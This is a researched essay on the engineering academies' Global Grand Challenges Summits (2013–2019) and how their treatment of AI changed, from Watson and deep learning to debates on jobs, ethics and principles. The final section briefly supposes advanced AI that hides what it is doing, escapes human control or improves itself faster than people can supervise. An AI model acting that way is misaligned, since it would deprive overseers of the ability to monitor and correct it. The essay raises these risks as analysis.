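# The Chinese Academy of Engineering and the Global Grand Challenges Summits

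## The three academies and the first summit, London 2013

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), the US National Academy of Engineering (NAE) and the UK's Royal Academy of Engineering (RAEng) have jointly held the Global Grand Challenges Summits (GGCS) since 2013, taking turns as host. Each summit brings senior engineers, executives and officials together with students and younger engineers to discuss problems such as clean energy, disease and natural disasters. Artificial intelligence (AI) was a small part of the agenda in 2013, but by 2019 it was in the title of one of the summit's two sub-themes.

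The academies met every second year until the pandemic. In 2021 they ran three webinars on Covid-19 instead of a summit. The dates and themes for 2019 and 2023 come from the Royal Academy of Engineering's overview of the series. C. D. Mote, then president of the NAE, gave the attendance for Beijing 2015 in his preface to Olson's *Grand Challenges for Engineering* (2016).

| Date | Place | Host | Theme | Attendance | Main AI content |
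|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 March 2013 | London | RAEng | Exploring collaborative approaches to tackling global grand challenges | Nearly 500 | One of four technologies in a session on "enriching life"; a speaker from IBM's Watson team |
| September 2015 | Beijing | CAE | – | More than 800 | AI as a tool for engineers |
| 2017 | Washington, DC | NAE | – | – | A workshop on reverse-engineering the brain |
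| 16–18 September 2019 | London | RAEng | Engineering in an unpredictable world | Over 700 | A sub-theme on whether AI and other technologies will change humanity for the better |
| 18–20 September 2023 | Beijing, with the NAE and RAEng online | CAE | Sustainable infrastructure, carbon neutrality and digital economy | – | No AI topic among the three main ones; the digital economy came nearest |

### Three academies, three relationships to government

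Each academy described itself in the printed programme for London, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Grand Challenges Summit* (2013). The NAE, founded in 1964, is a private nonprofit with more than 2,000 members, who elect new members. It works under the charter that Abraham Lincoln signed in 1863 for the National Academy of Sciences, and that charter requires it to investigate and report on technical questions whenever a federal department asks. It therefore advises the US government from outside. The RAEng, a registered charity, also offers policy advice, and says openly that it uses its international partnerships to ensure the UK benefits from foreign networks, expertise and investment.

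The CAE, founded in 1994, described itself in the same programme as "a national and independent organisation", which is hard to reconcile with its own budget. The 2022 budget, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the CAE as "a ministerial-level institution directly under the State Council", China's cabinet. The first duty it lists is to implement the theories, political line and strategies of the Chinese Communist Party. Later duties include advising on engineering policy, carrying out government commissions, and representing Chinese engineers in international bodies and at academic events, so co-hosting a summit is part of the CAE's official work.

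The choice of president is a good test of the Chinese Academy of Engineering's independence. The academy says in its public profile that its leaders are "elected entirely by CAE Members". In July 2026, however, it announced new leaders based on a notice from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, according to Caixin's *人事观察｜中国工程院换届 张玉卓领衔六名“60后”组成新班子* (2026). The new president, Zhang Yuzhuo, who is also the academy's Party secretary, came from the commission that supervises China's centrally owned state companies. Five days later the State Council formally appointed Zhang and removed the previous president, Li Xiaohong, according to The Beijing News' *张玉卓任中国工程院院长* (2026). The members may well vote too, but the government has the power to appoint and dismiss the president.

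A speaker whom the CAE sends abroad represents a state body, so a choice of topic, or a silence, may reflect official priorities as much as personal interest. This does not make CAE members poor engineers or insincere guests. The academy's closeness to power could also make it a more useful partner, because its members' views can easily reach national and regional decision-makers, for whom it runs about 150 advisory projects a year.

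The connection is close on AI. Pan Yunhe, a CAE member, argued in the academy's journal that the field was entering a new stage, and made suggestions for China's AI development (*Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, 2016). In November 2017 the science ministry announced a 27-person committee, headed by Pan, to advise on major AI decisions. Sixteen of the other members belonged to the CAE or its sister academy for the sciences, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Ideas from a summit could have reached the committee through these members, but their membership doesn't show that any did.

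### The 2008 Grand Challenges

The summits take their name and much of their subject matter from the 14 Grand Challenges for Engineering, a list of goals for the 21st century that the NAE published on 15 February 2008. An 18-member committee drew up the list at the request of the US National Science Foundation. William Perry, a former US secretary of defense, chaired the committee, and its members included Google's co-founder Larry Page, the geneticist Craig Venter and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The committee took suggestions from engineers and the public through a website for a year, and more than 50 specialists reviewed the outcome, according to the NAE's announcement, *21 Century's Grand Engineering Challenges Unveiled* (2008).

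Most of the committee worked at American universities and companies, with a few members from elsewhere, including Britain and Singapore. No member had a Chinese affiliation. The CAE became a partner five years later, after others had set the project's goals.

The committee declined to rank the goals. They are to:

- bring down the cost of solar energy
- generate power from nuclear fusion
- capture and store carbon
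- keep the nitrogen cycle in balance
- give people access to clean water
- repair and improve the infrastructure of cities
- make better use of information in health care
- design more effective medicines
- reverse-engineer the brain
- stop nuclear terrorism
- make cyberspace secure
- improve virtual reality
- tailor learning to the individual
- build new tools for scientific discovery.

The 2008 list does not name AI. Two of its goals, on nuclear terror and cyberspace, concern dangers that technology itself creates, so the committee was willing to include that kind of problem. Mote later wrote in his preface to Olson's volume that some of the challenges "bear on the very survival of society", but the committee had not included intelligent machines among them.

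The closest it came was the goal of reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how the brain functions well enough to build things on the same principles. Dharmendra Modha, an IBM researcher who works on computers modelled on the brain, reposted the NAE's full explanation of that goal within days, in *Reverse-engineer the brain* (Modha, 2008). Much of the explanation is about AI. The NAE observed that computers had mastered narrow skills such as chess, while general-purpose AI "has remained elusive". It suggested that this was partly because the pioneers of AI had paid too little attention to real brains, much as aeronautical engineers had approached flight without learning much from birds. The comparison is odd, because those engineers succeeded in building aeroplanes that flew. The NAE also suggested that if engineers could discover how brains produce intelligence, they might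 reproduce it the way assembly lines turn out cars.

The technical case rested on differences between nerve cells and the computers of the day. A nerve cell typically has tens of thousands of connections to its neighbours, while a switch in a conventional computer has two or three. Nerve cells can also be excited to varying degrees, whereas a logic gate is either on or off. The brain handles many streams of information at once, while a basic PC worked one step at a time. The NAE expected that engineers who copied these features could build far more powerful machines, but nobody could yet read the brain's signalling code. Cells fire at different rates, sometimes in bursts and often in synchrony, through circuits too tangled to trace.

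The rest of the explanation lists benefits, from speech recognition and factory vision systems, which the NAE said had already gained from brain research, to chips that might restore lost memory and implants to control artificial limbs. It does not mention risks. The NAE described implants that could "literally read the thoughts" of immobilized patients without raising privacy, and it looked forward to mass-produced intelligence without discussing jobs, misuse or control. Engineers had not yet managed to build AI, and the NAE treated it as an unsolved engineering problem. The academy's attitude has since changed. The theme of its annual meeting in October 2025 was "Our Future with Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks" (National Academy of Engineering, 2025).

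### London, 12–13 March 2013

The first summit was also the three academies' first joint project. It took place at the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), and its partners included the American defence company Lockheed Martin and Britain's engineering research council. The organisers expected more than 400 people, according to *Summit to tackle global engineering challenges* in the trade publication Eureka. Accounts of the final attendance range from 450 to nearly 500. The higher figure appeared in the programme, which was printed before the event, and the CAE repeated it afterwards, so it may not be a headcount.

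Ann Dowling, head of engineering at the University of Cambridge, chaired the steering group. In the welcome to the programme, she described the 14 challenges as "a provocation" that would help engineers think about how they work with each other, with other disciplines and with the public. She thanked four fellow members by name for helping to organise the event: three deans at American universities and a vice president of Microsoft Research. The four were American and British, but the group was officially international and Dowling's list was not complete, so the group may have included a CAE member.

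The summit was a large public conference. Its six sessions covered sustainability, health, education, enriching life, technology and growth, and resilience, and each had a keynote speaker and a panel. Venter gave an opening address, and Bill Gates spoke by video link on the second afternoon. Three more members of the 2008 committee joined Venter on the platform: the chemical engineer Robert Langer, the development scholar Calestous Juma and the inventor Dean Kamen. The summit also included a student day, a short film competition and a closing panel of young engineers, and eight American universities announced scholarships there for graduate students from abroad. The academies did not plan to negotiate or draft anything, and the programme had no closed session for experts from the three countries.

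AI came up on the second morning, in the session on enriching life. The organisers introduced the session as a look at emerging technologies, "from 3D printing, to artificial intelligence, to synthetic biology", and also listed air-cleaning clothes. They asked how these might enhance art, storytelling and the ways people interact and understand themselves. There was one speaker for each technology. Eric Brown, director of Watson technologies at IBM, covered AI. Neil Gershenfeld of MIT works on digital fabrication, the designer Alexandra Daisy Ginsberg on synthetic biology, and the fashion designer Helen Storey on the clothes.

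Watson was a question-answering system that IBM built to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which contestants race to identify what a clue describes. It took a clue in ordinary English, searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one against many kinds of evidence and pressed the buzzer only when its best answer scored highly enough. In February 2011 it beat two of the show's great champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, in an exhibition match. Brown had been a technical lead on the project since 2007, and by the time of the summit he was leading an effort to adapt Watson to help doctors make clinical decisions. Watson was the summit's only example of AI. It was a narrow system like those the NAE had written about in 2008, though much more impressive than a chess program, and it owed little to neuroscience, which the NAE had recommended as a route to AI.

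The organisers did not mention AI as a risk anywhere in the programme, even in the session on resilience, where it would have fitted most naturally. According to that session's introduction, new technologies "also bring new dependencies and new threats", and the topics included cybersecurity, floods, disaster relief and energy supply, but not AI. The speakers were specialists in disaster recovery, energy, tunnelling and flood forecasting, together with Bran Ferren, a designer and technologist. One question for the session on technology and growth was whether growth was worth pursuing at all, but the organisers' description did not mention automation or lost jobs. In the session on sustainability, they identified the "greatest risks to mankind's existence" as climate change and the pressure of population on resources.

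This is evidence of what the organisers planned, and only indirectly of what people said. Brown may have taken a question about machines replacing doctors, and some of the talks survive on video, such as the opening speeches in the IET's *Welcome addresses [Global Grand Challenges Summit]* (2013). But if the organisers had regarded AI as a hazard, they would probably have said so somewhere in a 40-page programme that covered terrorism, pandemics and energy security. In 2013 the three academies presented AI as something that might improve the stories people tell.

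Three of the 30 speakers in the six sessions were Chinese, and all three spoke on the recommendation of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), according to its *Global Grand Challenges Summit Held in London* (2013). Zhan Qimin, a cancer biologist and vice president of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, joined the health panel. Zhang Jianyun, a hydrologist who had overseen flood forecasting for all of China, spoke on resilience. Li Yingtao, who ran the telecoms company Huawei's research arm, the 2012 Laboratories, joined the technology and growth panel and was the only one of the three from the computing industry. No Chinese speaker sat on the panel that discussed AI, and people from American or British institutions gave all six keynotes. The CAE did not mention AI in its own account of the summit.

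The CAE's senior representative was Song Jian, honorary chairman of its governing board, who replied to the welcome address and spoke again at the close. Song was a missile engineer and control theorist who had been president of the CAE and, before that, China's top science official. He had also applied control theory to population growth and become a leading advocate of the one-child policy. That history is relevant to his closing speech, in which he argued that curiosity drives basic science but society's needs drive engineering, so engineering can set directions for governments and politicians. He said that the CAE, as a national think tank, should advise them. He then invited the audience to the second summit, in China in 2015.

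## Beijing 2015 and Washington 2017: AI as a tool for engineers

The CAE hosted its first summit in Beijing on 15 and 16 September 2015, and attendance rose to more than 800. Premier Li Keqiang sent a letter for the opening ceremony, offering China's help in meeting global challenges and calling for "a community of common development and shared interests", as Cheng (2015) reported in *Beijing summit tackles global challenges*. Li was referring to resource shortages, pollution, climate change, disasters and epidemics, according to Xinhua's *Address global challenges* (2015). He did not name AI among these challenges, and he presented innovation as part of the answer.

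Chinese engineers had a much larger role than in 2013. The advance agenda posted by Peking University's College of Engineering listed seven sessions, each with one speaker from China, one from the United States and one from Britain. Seven of the 21 planned speakers were therefore Chinese, compared with three out of 30 in London, and six of the seven were CAE members. China's environment minister, Chen Jining, was to chair the session on sustainability.

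The other sessions covered urban infrastructure, health, quality of life, energy, education, and security and disaster recovery. None was about AI, and no talk had AI in its title, although the agenda left three titles blank. A few talks covered related subjects. Molly Coye, from the University of California, Los Angeles, discussed information technology in medicine, and Jack Cohen of the University of Warwick discussed virtual reality. AI could easily have come up in the education session, where speakers considered how to tailor teaching to each student on a mass scale, according to EPC (2015), the council of Britain's engineering professors.

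One of the CAE's speakers, Pan Yunhe, was an AI specialist, but he spoke about the problems of China's cities. The simplest explanation is that the organisers built the sessions around the NAE's 2008 list of 14 goals, which included cities but not AI.

The subject was probably not too sensitive for a Chinese audience. Six days before the summit, the World Economic Forum held a session called *What If: Machines Outsmart Us All?* (2015) at its meeting in Dalian, in north-eastern China. The organisers asked what would happen if machine intelligence advanced "beyond the control of its creators", and broadcast the discussion live with Mandarin interpretation.

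Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, gave the first of three opening speeches in Beijing. Cheng quoted Li's letter but did not report what Ma said, or whether he discussed AI or robots, which would have been natural subjects for him.

### The papers from Beijing

The CAE's journal *Engineering* published papers from the summit in its first issue of 2016. The presidents of the three academies wrote a joint article about global dangers, including climate change, infectious disease, terrorism, financial instability and cyberattacks. AI was not on their list. The issue's editorial dealt mainly with climate and energy, and its writers put great hope in nuclear fusion.

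Charles Holliday, who chaired both the NAE and the oil company Shell, gave another of the opening speeches, which the journal printed. Holliday (2016) did not mention AI, but he urged the engineers to spread new technology as quickly and widely as possible. He thought that progress on the 14 goals was far too slow and told them, "We are going to have to run." He also urged them to describe their work in terms that outsiders could understand and to give it a memorable brand.

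Holliday illustrated the last point with an example from DuPont, where he had worked. The company was a big producer of chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer. Once scientists had established the damage, DuPont had five years to find and supply a replacement, so it and its competitors agreed to license their technology to each other without royalties. This is a good argument for sharing a remedy but a weaker one for spreading every new technology quickly, because chlorofluorocarbons were themselves a widely used product whose dangers became clear only later. Holliday also offered three tests of an ethical decision: whether an engineer would be proud to explain it to a manager, would be proud to explain it to family, and could accept an accurate account of it on a newspaper's front page. These tests could expose dishonesty, but an honest engineer could pass all three and still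 build something harmful.

Other contributors did write about technology that can do harm. O'Neill's *Insecurity by Design* (2016) addressed the poor security of everyday internet-connected devices. McNutt's *Climate Intervention* (2016) considered how deliberate attempts to alter the climate might affect global security. Clarke (2016) warned that climate change would worsen existing political tensions and force millions of people to migrate. Dean Kamen's *The Greatest Global Grand Challenge* (2016) was about education. The engineers in Beijing were willing to discuss global dangers, including some their own profession had created, but they do not seem to have seen AI as one in 2015.

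### Washington, 18–20 July 2017

The NAE hosted the third summit, mostly at George Washington University. About 900 people attended, more than half of them students from nearly 150 universities in the three countries. In his speech *Realizing the Vision of the Grand Challenges for Engineering* (2017), NAE president Mote called it the largest programme in the academy's history.

AI now had a place on the programme, in a workshop it shared with virtual reality. Michael Abrash, chief scientist of Oculus, spoke on virtual reality. Jeffrey Dean, who led the research group Google Brain, spoke on AI, according to the CAE journal's report, Bartolomeo's *Third Global Grand Challenges Summit for Engineering* (2017). The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), in *Summit Brings Global Attention to 'Grand Challenges'* (2017), named climate change, women in engineering and virtual reality as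 the hot topics, but not AI.

### Dean's case for deep learning

Dean was using the NAE's 14 goals to frame his talks at the time. Two months after the summit, he gave one such talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where prize-winning mathematicians and computer scientists meet young researchers. He gave another in San Jose in March 2018. The Washington talk probably covered much the same material.

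In Heidelberg, Dean began *Deep Learning and the Grand Engineering Challenges* by explaining how the technique works. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple mathematical units, joined by connections that each carry an adjustable number. The network takes in the raw pixels of a photograph and predicts, for example, whether it shows a cat or a dog. If the prediction is wrong, a procedure called backpropagation changes each number slightly so that the network is more likely to be right about similar pictures. After many rounds, the network has learned which features matter without a programmer having to describe what a cat looks like.

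Dean stressed that the basic algorithms dated from the 1980s and 1990s. As an undergraduate he had thought that a computer 60 times faster would make neural networks useful, but they needed one about a million times faster. Such computers existed by 2017. The winning error rate in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3% in 2016, and Dean concluded that computers could now see.

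He expected machine learning to help with all 14 goals to different degrees, and discussed five of them. For urban infrastructure, he predicted that self-driving cars would be on the roads within a few years and would reduce pollution and the need for parking. His medical example was diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness but is very treatable if doctors catch it early. Doctors grade photographs of the retina from one to five. Two specialists gave the same photograph the same grade only 60% of the time, and a specialist who graded it again a few hours later gave the same grade only 65% of the time. Google therefore had seven specialists grade each image, and collected about a million judgements on 150,000 images. The network it trained on them was more accurate than the median specialist.

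Dean's example for engineering better medicines came from chemistry. Chemists use simulators to predict a molecule's properties, and one run can take an hour. His colleagues trained a neural network on the simulator's inputs and outputs. It could then make the same predictions 300,000 times faster, with no detectable loss of accuracy. With that speed, a chemist could screen 100 million molecules and study the most promising thousand in detail. The network would presumably inherit any errors in the simulator, but for a first screening the speed could matter far more.

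The NAE had hoped in 2008 that brain research would help engineers build AI, whereas Dean's brain example was of AI helping scientists understand the brain. Neuroscientists cut brain tissue into thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and try to follow each nerve cell from one slice to the next. Google and the Max Planck Institute had trained networks to do this tracing, and in about 18 months the distance a network could trace before making a mistake had grown roughly a thousandfold. Dean thought they were close to being able to map a songbird's whole brain.

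These results were impressive, but each task was narrow, and the researchers had plenty of data and a clear way to tell whether an answer was right. The results do not show that AI would help as much with nuclear terrorism or the nitrogen cycle, which Dean did not discuss in detail. But he was still confident about the whole list in San Jose, where he expected "significant breakthroughs" on some of the goals, according to BigDATAwire's *Jeff Dean Thinks AI Can Solve Grand Challenges*.

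Dean also wanted to add two goals to the 14: letting everyone communicate across languages and building flexible, general-purpose AI. His proposal would have made AI a goal in its own right as well as a means of reaching the others. He credited the original list partly to the Chinese academy, which had no part in it.

Dean was already interested in having AI build AI. He estimated that only about a thousand organisations had the experts to use machine learning well, while ten million could benefit from it. His colleagues had built a system that proposed designs for neural networks, trained each one for a few hours, measured its accuracy and used the results to propose better designs. On a small image-recognition problem, one of its designs was among the best anyone had produced. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk pay close attention to this kind of work, because AI that improves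 AI could advance faster than humans can supervise it. Dean presented it as a way round the shortage of experts. BigDATAwire's account of the San Jose talk mentions only one danger, that a self-driving car might have an accident.

### A warning from outside engineering

The clearest warning about AI in Washington came from Rajiv Shah, president of the Rockefeller Foundation and a former head of the US government's aid agency. Most of his keynote on 19 July was about hunger, electricity and what engineers could do for the poor. He then warned that progress brings risks, because people might understand a technology less well than they think, or might deliberately use it to gain power or wage war (Shah, 2017, *Remarks by Dr. Rajiv Shah from the National Academy of Engineering*).

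Shah said that his own foundation had helped to pay for a cyclotron, a machine for studying atoms, at Berkeley in the 1930s. It fully realised only after the Second World War that such investments had contributed to the atomic bomb. He asked, "What are the cyclotrons of our day?" and suggested gene editing, cyberattacks and AI. He warned that AI in the workplace could "dehumanize whole swaths of the global population", and described service workers whose shifts an algorithm sets to suit the employer. An algorithm that helps doctors to save a child, he added, could also condemn the child's parent to bad credit and poverty.

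Shah then quoted the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Shah acknowledged that such fears might sound like a film plot, but said they were "something to be taken seriously" when they came from someone so steeped in technology. His keynote thus raised catastrophic AI risk with an audience of British, Chinese and American engineers in July 2017, but only briefly and on Musk's authority. He did not explain how AI might endanger humanity, and his own examples concerned jobs, credit and dignity.

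Shah's remedy was for engineers to become "moral leaders" and for more of them to work in government and charities. He observed that building drones for a defence contractor paid better than using them to help Kenyan farmers. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Northrop Grumman sponsored the summit. Shah also announced grants to organisations that defend science in public debate, but no project on AI risk. The next day, Northrop Grumman's chief executive, Wes Bush, made a more general appeal, telling students that they would understand new technologies better than most people and so had a responsibility to make sure that these served humankind (Mitchell, 2017, *Engineers, Technologists Drive the World Forward*).

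The neuroscientist Christof Koch, president of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, spoke in Washington on reverse-engineering the brain. At another event that year, he suggested that connecting AI chips to human brains might be the best way to address the worry that machines could outpace people, according to GeekWire (2017). He may not have raised that worry in Washington.

Mote sounded more anxious by October, three months after the summit, when he opened the NAE's annual meeting. The theme was autonomy, meaning machines such as self-driving cars and drones that act without a human operator. Mote said autonomy was "running away with us" because inventors had taken it straight to market before anyone had dealt with the issues, and he expected the consequences to be disruptive. The meeting included a talk by Patrick Lin, who specializes in the ethics of technology.

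### China's AI plan and the CAE's part in it

The CAE did much more work on AI in China than its role at the Washington summit suggests. Between the two summits, Pan and his colleagues worked on a strategy they called AI 2.0. They recommended research in five areas: learning from big data, combining text with images and sound, pooling the intelligence of large groups online, joining human and machine intelligence, and building autonomous systems. All five reappeared in the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, in which China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The State Council dated the plan 8 July 2017 and published it on 20 July, the last day of the Washington summit.

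In the plan, the State Council also warned that AI could change employment, invade privacy and unsettle law, ethics and international relations, and called for safe, reliable and controllable AI. Shah had raised some of the same concerns in Washington the day before.

The summit would have been a good place to compare them, but there is no sign that anyone did. Bartolomeo, NSPE and Mitchell all reported on the event without mentioning AI 2.0 or the plan. The plan came out too late for most of the speakers, but Pan's paper on AI 2.0 had been in print since 2016. The Chinese speakers Bartolomeo listed were the climate scientist Ding Yihui, the urban planner Wu Zhiqiang, and Deng Zhonghan, a CAE member who ran the chip company Vimicro and gave one of the keynotes. Deng was best placed of the three to talk about AI, and may have done so. In the passage NSPE quoted, he told the audience that "challenges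 are equal to opportunities" and that engineers would always play a leading role in solving them.

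## London 2019: a day on whether AI will change humanity for the better

The RAEng hosted the fourth summit at the Queen Elizabeth Hall in London from 16 to 18 September 2019. AI had shared one workshop with virtual reality in Washington, but it was the leading topic on the first full day in London, when the question for debate was "Will AI and other transformational technologies change humanity for the better?" The second day's question was "Can we sustain 10 billion people?"

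John Lazar, the software engineer who chaired the steering committee, told Excell (2019), of The Engineer magazine, that he had wanted to modernise the 2008 list of challenges and make it simpler for young engineers. Lazar rejected the idea that AI's direction was inevitable. He said people could "shape it" and "contain it", but only with a huge amount of political will and collaboration. He did not explain what containing AI would involve. He also warned that engineers who work in narrow silos cause problems they do not foresee, and gave social media as an example.

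The Royal Academy of Engineering listed 14 example topics under the AI question. About half were risks or could easily lead to discussion of risks: AI bias, employment, automation, equitable access, mental health, secure cyberspace and unintended consequences. The rest included ethics, robotics, health care, genetics and longer lives. This was a big change from 2013, when the organisers introduced AI as something that might enhance art and storytelling.

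It is not clear how many people came. The RAEng gives "over 700" on its page about the series, but 900 in its report of one of the keynotes. It had expected more than 900, so the higher figure may be the forecast. *Engineers Of The World, Unite!* (Ballon, 2019) put the crowd at 600, about half of them students. Others watched a livestream or attended satellite events abroad.

### Jobs and the skills gap

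The first day had four panels of about an hour each, according to *Transformational Technology Takes Center Stage* (O'Neill, 2020), a report for the CAE's journal. Each panellist gave a short presentation, and then the audience asked questions. The first session had five panellists and a moderator, so nobody could have spoken for more than a few minutes.

That session was about AI and work. Hayaatun Sillem, the RAEng's chief executive, moderated. The panellists were Juergen Maier, chief executive of Siemens in the UK; Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, who also spoke at the 2023 summit; Chris Benson, an AI strategist at Lockheed Martin; the technology entrepreneur William Tunstall-Pedoe; and Deng Zhonghan of Vimicro, who had given a keynote in Washington.

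They soon turned to the jobs that AI would create and destroy, and who would win and lose. A related worry was that too few people had the skills to work with AI. Maier proposed "a very different approach towards lifelong learning". Sillem agreed, and said the UK needed to "recalibrate" its education system so that people upgraded their own "software" more often.

Retraining helps people who lose their jobs only if there are new jobs they can get. In the remarks O'Neill quoted, neither Maier nor Sillem said who should pay for the training, or what should happen to people who could not move into new work. In the agenda, the organisers had asked how businesses could take advantage of AI and what workforce they would need. All five panellists came from business, and none represented workers.

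### Floridi's case for engineers

Luciano Floridi, a University of Oxford philosopher who specialises in information ethics, moderated the second session, on ethical AI. In its advance agenda for the session, the Royal Academy of Engineering (2019) asked which decisions people should let machines make, whether the answers would be fair, and "how will we know if they go wrong?"

The panellists discussed establishing internationally agreed ethical principles for developing AI and the importance of a diverse workforce in AI and data science, according to O'Neill, whose one-sentence summary does not name them. Principles could give companies and governments in different countries a common standard, and a more diverse team might notice that a system works badly for people unlike its designers. But someone has to enforce the principles, and a diverse team can still build a biased system from biased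 data.

For the principles, O'Neill cited a paper by Floridi and Josh Cowls, who had compared several existing sets and reduced them to five principles: AI should do good, avoid harm, respect human autonomy and be just, and people should be able to understand how it works and who is responsible for it.

China had its own AI principles by then. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, had published the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019 after consulting Peking and Tsinghua universities, among others, according to Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (2019). They include a call for research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. A comparison with Western principles would have suited this session well, but O'Neill did not mention one.

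After the conference, Floridi told O'Neill that debates about AI were too often "unanchored", especially on social, ethical and legal questions. He thought only engineers could give those debates "a grounding in real science, real technology, real solutions".

This view has some merit. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. A philosopher can argue that the bank owes a rejected applicant an explanation. An engineer can find out whether the system can provide one, how often it makes mistakes, and whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than others. Without that knowledge, the philosopher might demand something nobody can build, or overlook a fault that a simple test would reveal.

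The session, at least as O'Neill reported it, is poor evidence for Floridi's claim. A panel of lawyers could just as easily have recommended agreed principles and a diverse workforce. An answer more specific to engineering would have been, for example, a way to test for bias or a design that lets a person overrule the machine. The panellists may have discussed such things in the parts of the hour that O'Neill left out.

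Floridi also went too far in saying that only engineers could ground the debate. The engineers who built social media knew the technology better than anyone but did not foresee its effects. For that reason, Lazar wanted engineers to work with people from other disciplines. Knowledge of today's technology is also less useful for judging dangers that would come from much more capable systems.

### Medicine, robots and rockets

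O'Neill thought the benefits of AI were clearest in medicine and "murkier" elsewhere. Most of the AI in the third session, on transformative technology, was medical. Jackie Hunter, an executive at the London company BenevolentAI, explained how its software looks for new drugs. It reads millions of published research documents and extracts facts about diseases, medicines and the biology that connects them. It then joins these facts into a network, which the company calls a knowledge graph. Researchers can search the graph for a link between a medicine and a disease that nobody has noticed, perhaps because the evidence is split between two fields' journals. They still have to test any link they find.

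Hunter also described a system that the AI company DeepMind had developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It examined a scan of the eye and recommended how to refer the patient. It could do this for dozens of eye conditions as accurately as top specialists, whereas Dean's example from 2017 had dealt with only one disease.

The household robots came from the Toyota Research Institute, which was teaching them to load a dishwasher. Rob Meyerson, a former head of the space company Blue Origin, talked about reusable rockets and recommended another look at nuclear propulsion. O'Neill did not report speakers raising any risks or proposing any safeguards in this session, although a wrong referral could cause a patient to lose their sight. Hunter expected data scientists, biologists and doctors to work together more closely, which might help them catch such errors.

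The fourth session was about African inventors, including Brian Turyabagye of Uganda, whose company was testing a jacket that diagnoses pneumonia in children. Only the first two sessions were mainly about the effects of AI on society.

AI came up again briefly on the second day, in a panel on health. The moderator, Loubna Bouarfa, ran a company that uses AI to match patients with drugs. O'Neill (2020) reported in *Sustainable Solutions* that she wanted legislation strong enough to protect data privacy but flexible enough not to stifle innovation. This was the only call for a law in either of O'Neill's articles.

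### What the Chinese participants said

Deng was the only Chinese speaker O'Neill named from the first day. A photograph in the article shows Deng on the panel about work, but O'Neill did not quote or paraphrase him. O'Neill did not quote or paraphrase Greene, Benson or Tunstall-Pedoe either, so the omission is not evidence of how much Deng contributed. The RAEng put recordings of the sessions online, and they may include his remarks.

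In a press release issued before the summit (Royal Academy of Engineering, 2019), the CAE's president, Li Xiaohong, said that engineering would play a leading role in meeting global challenges, and that this would require work across disciplines and professions. He hoped that participants would "jointly build a community with a better, shared future for mankind", which is close to a foreign-policy slogan of President Xi Jinping. None of the three academy presidents mentioned AI in their statements. Ann Dowling, by then president of the RAEng, came nearest when she said that rapid technological change had brought "unanticipated consequences".

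Li probably did not travel to London. His predecessor, Zhou Ji, led the Chinese delegation, according to Chongqing University's *CQU students win second prize in Global Grand Challenges Summit*.

Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business, spoke about City Brain in a session on cities on the second day. Alibaba had developed the system in Hangzhou, its home city. City Brain collects real-time data about the city and uses it to manage traffic. In 2015 Hangzhou was the 30th most congested city in the world, according to the navigation company TomTom. By 2018, with City Brain in operation, it had improved to 143rd. Wang hoped the system could also save water.

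The improvement is striking, but a ranking also depends on how traffic changed in other cities and on how many cities TomTom measured. Hangzhou may have made other changes too. A system that monitors a whole city's traffic could also help the authorities monitor its residents. O'Neill did not say whether Wang or anyone in the audience raised this risk, so the best-documented Chinese contribution on data and automation was about benefits.

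The hydrologist Zhang Jianyun, who had also spoken in 2013, described China's efforts to cope with shrinking rivers. Sillem said afterwards that on the second day there had been "differences in approaches and emphasis" among the American, British and Chinese engineers on issues such as sustainability, but she did not say what the differences were.

Accounts by Chinese participants are not much more informative about AI. *Beihang Teachers and Students Invited to Attend 4th Global Grand Challenges Summit* (Ma, 2019), an article from Beihang University in Beijing, lists the session topics, including what AI means for work and life and which digital technologies fit our ethical values. It does not report what the speakers said about them.

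The three countries cooperated most closely in the student competition. About 300 undergraduates worked in 50 teams, each with members from China, the United States and Britain, and Deng was one of the judges. The organisers asked for ideas about either the impact of AI or the needs of 10 billion people. The projects that universities praised mostly addressed the needs of 10 billion people. A team that made cheap sanitary pads from discarded clothes won every round of pitches, according to Olin College's *Engineering in an Unpredictable World* (2019). Taiyuan University of Technology (TYUT, 2019) reported on a bottle that grows edible algae by day and serves as a solar lamp at night.

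When Excell asked about China and national security, Lazar acknowledged that the international situation was difficult, but said that in his experience of the Chinese academy, "they're engineers like us" who see a problem and want to solve it. This attitude probably made the student teams possible, but it would be less helpful where the three governments wanted different things from AI.

### The risks that were missing

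The social and ethical risks of AI include job losses, bias and unequal access. Many of these come from systems that people already use, so researchers can measure the harm, and employers and lawmakers can try to reduce it. Catastrophic AI risks are those that could cause harm on the scale of humanity. The worst are existential risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in an interview with Sergay, defined an existential risk as one that "might wipe out humanity". For example, people might use advanced AI to design weapons, or lose control of a system whose goals conflicted with their own. Retraining workers would not prevent either of these, and people might have no chance to learn from the first mistake.

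The agenda's question about how we will know if machines go wrong applies both to a biased loan system and to a far more capable one that hides what it is doing. But the RAEng's description of that session was about fairness and people handing over decisions to machines. The agenda had no session on losing control of advanced AI, AI that improves itself, or the use of AI to attack computer networks or create diseases. Autonomous weapons were also missing, although Lockheed Martin sponsored the summit and had an employee on the first panel. The organisers also did not ask whether competition between the United States and China might lead developers to neglect safety, which would have been a good question for this audience.

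Speakers could still have raised these subjects under headings as broad as "unintended consequences", but neither O'Neill nor Doyle reported that they did. Doyle's *Engineers gather to discuss global grand challenges* lists AI among the summit's topics but is mainly about climate and carbon capture, as one would expect in a magazine for chemical engineers.

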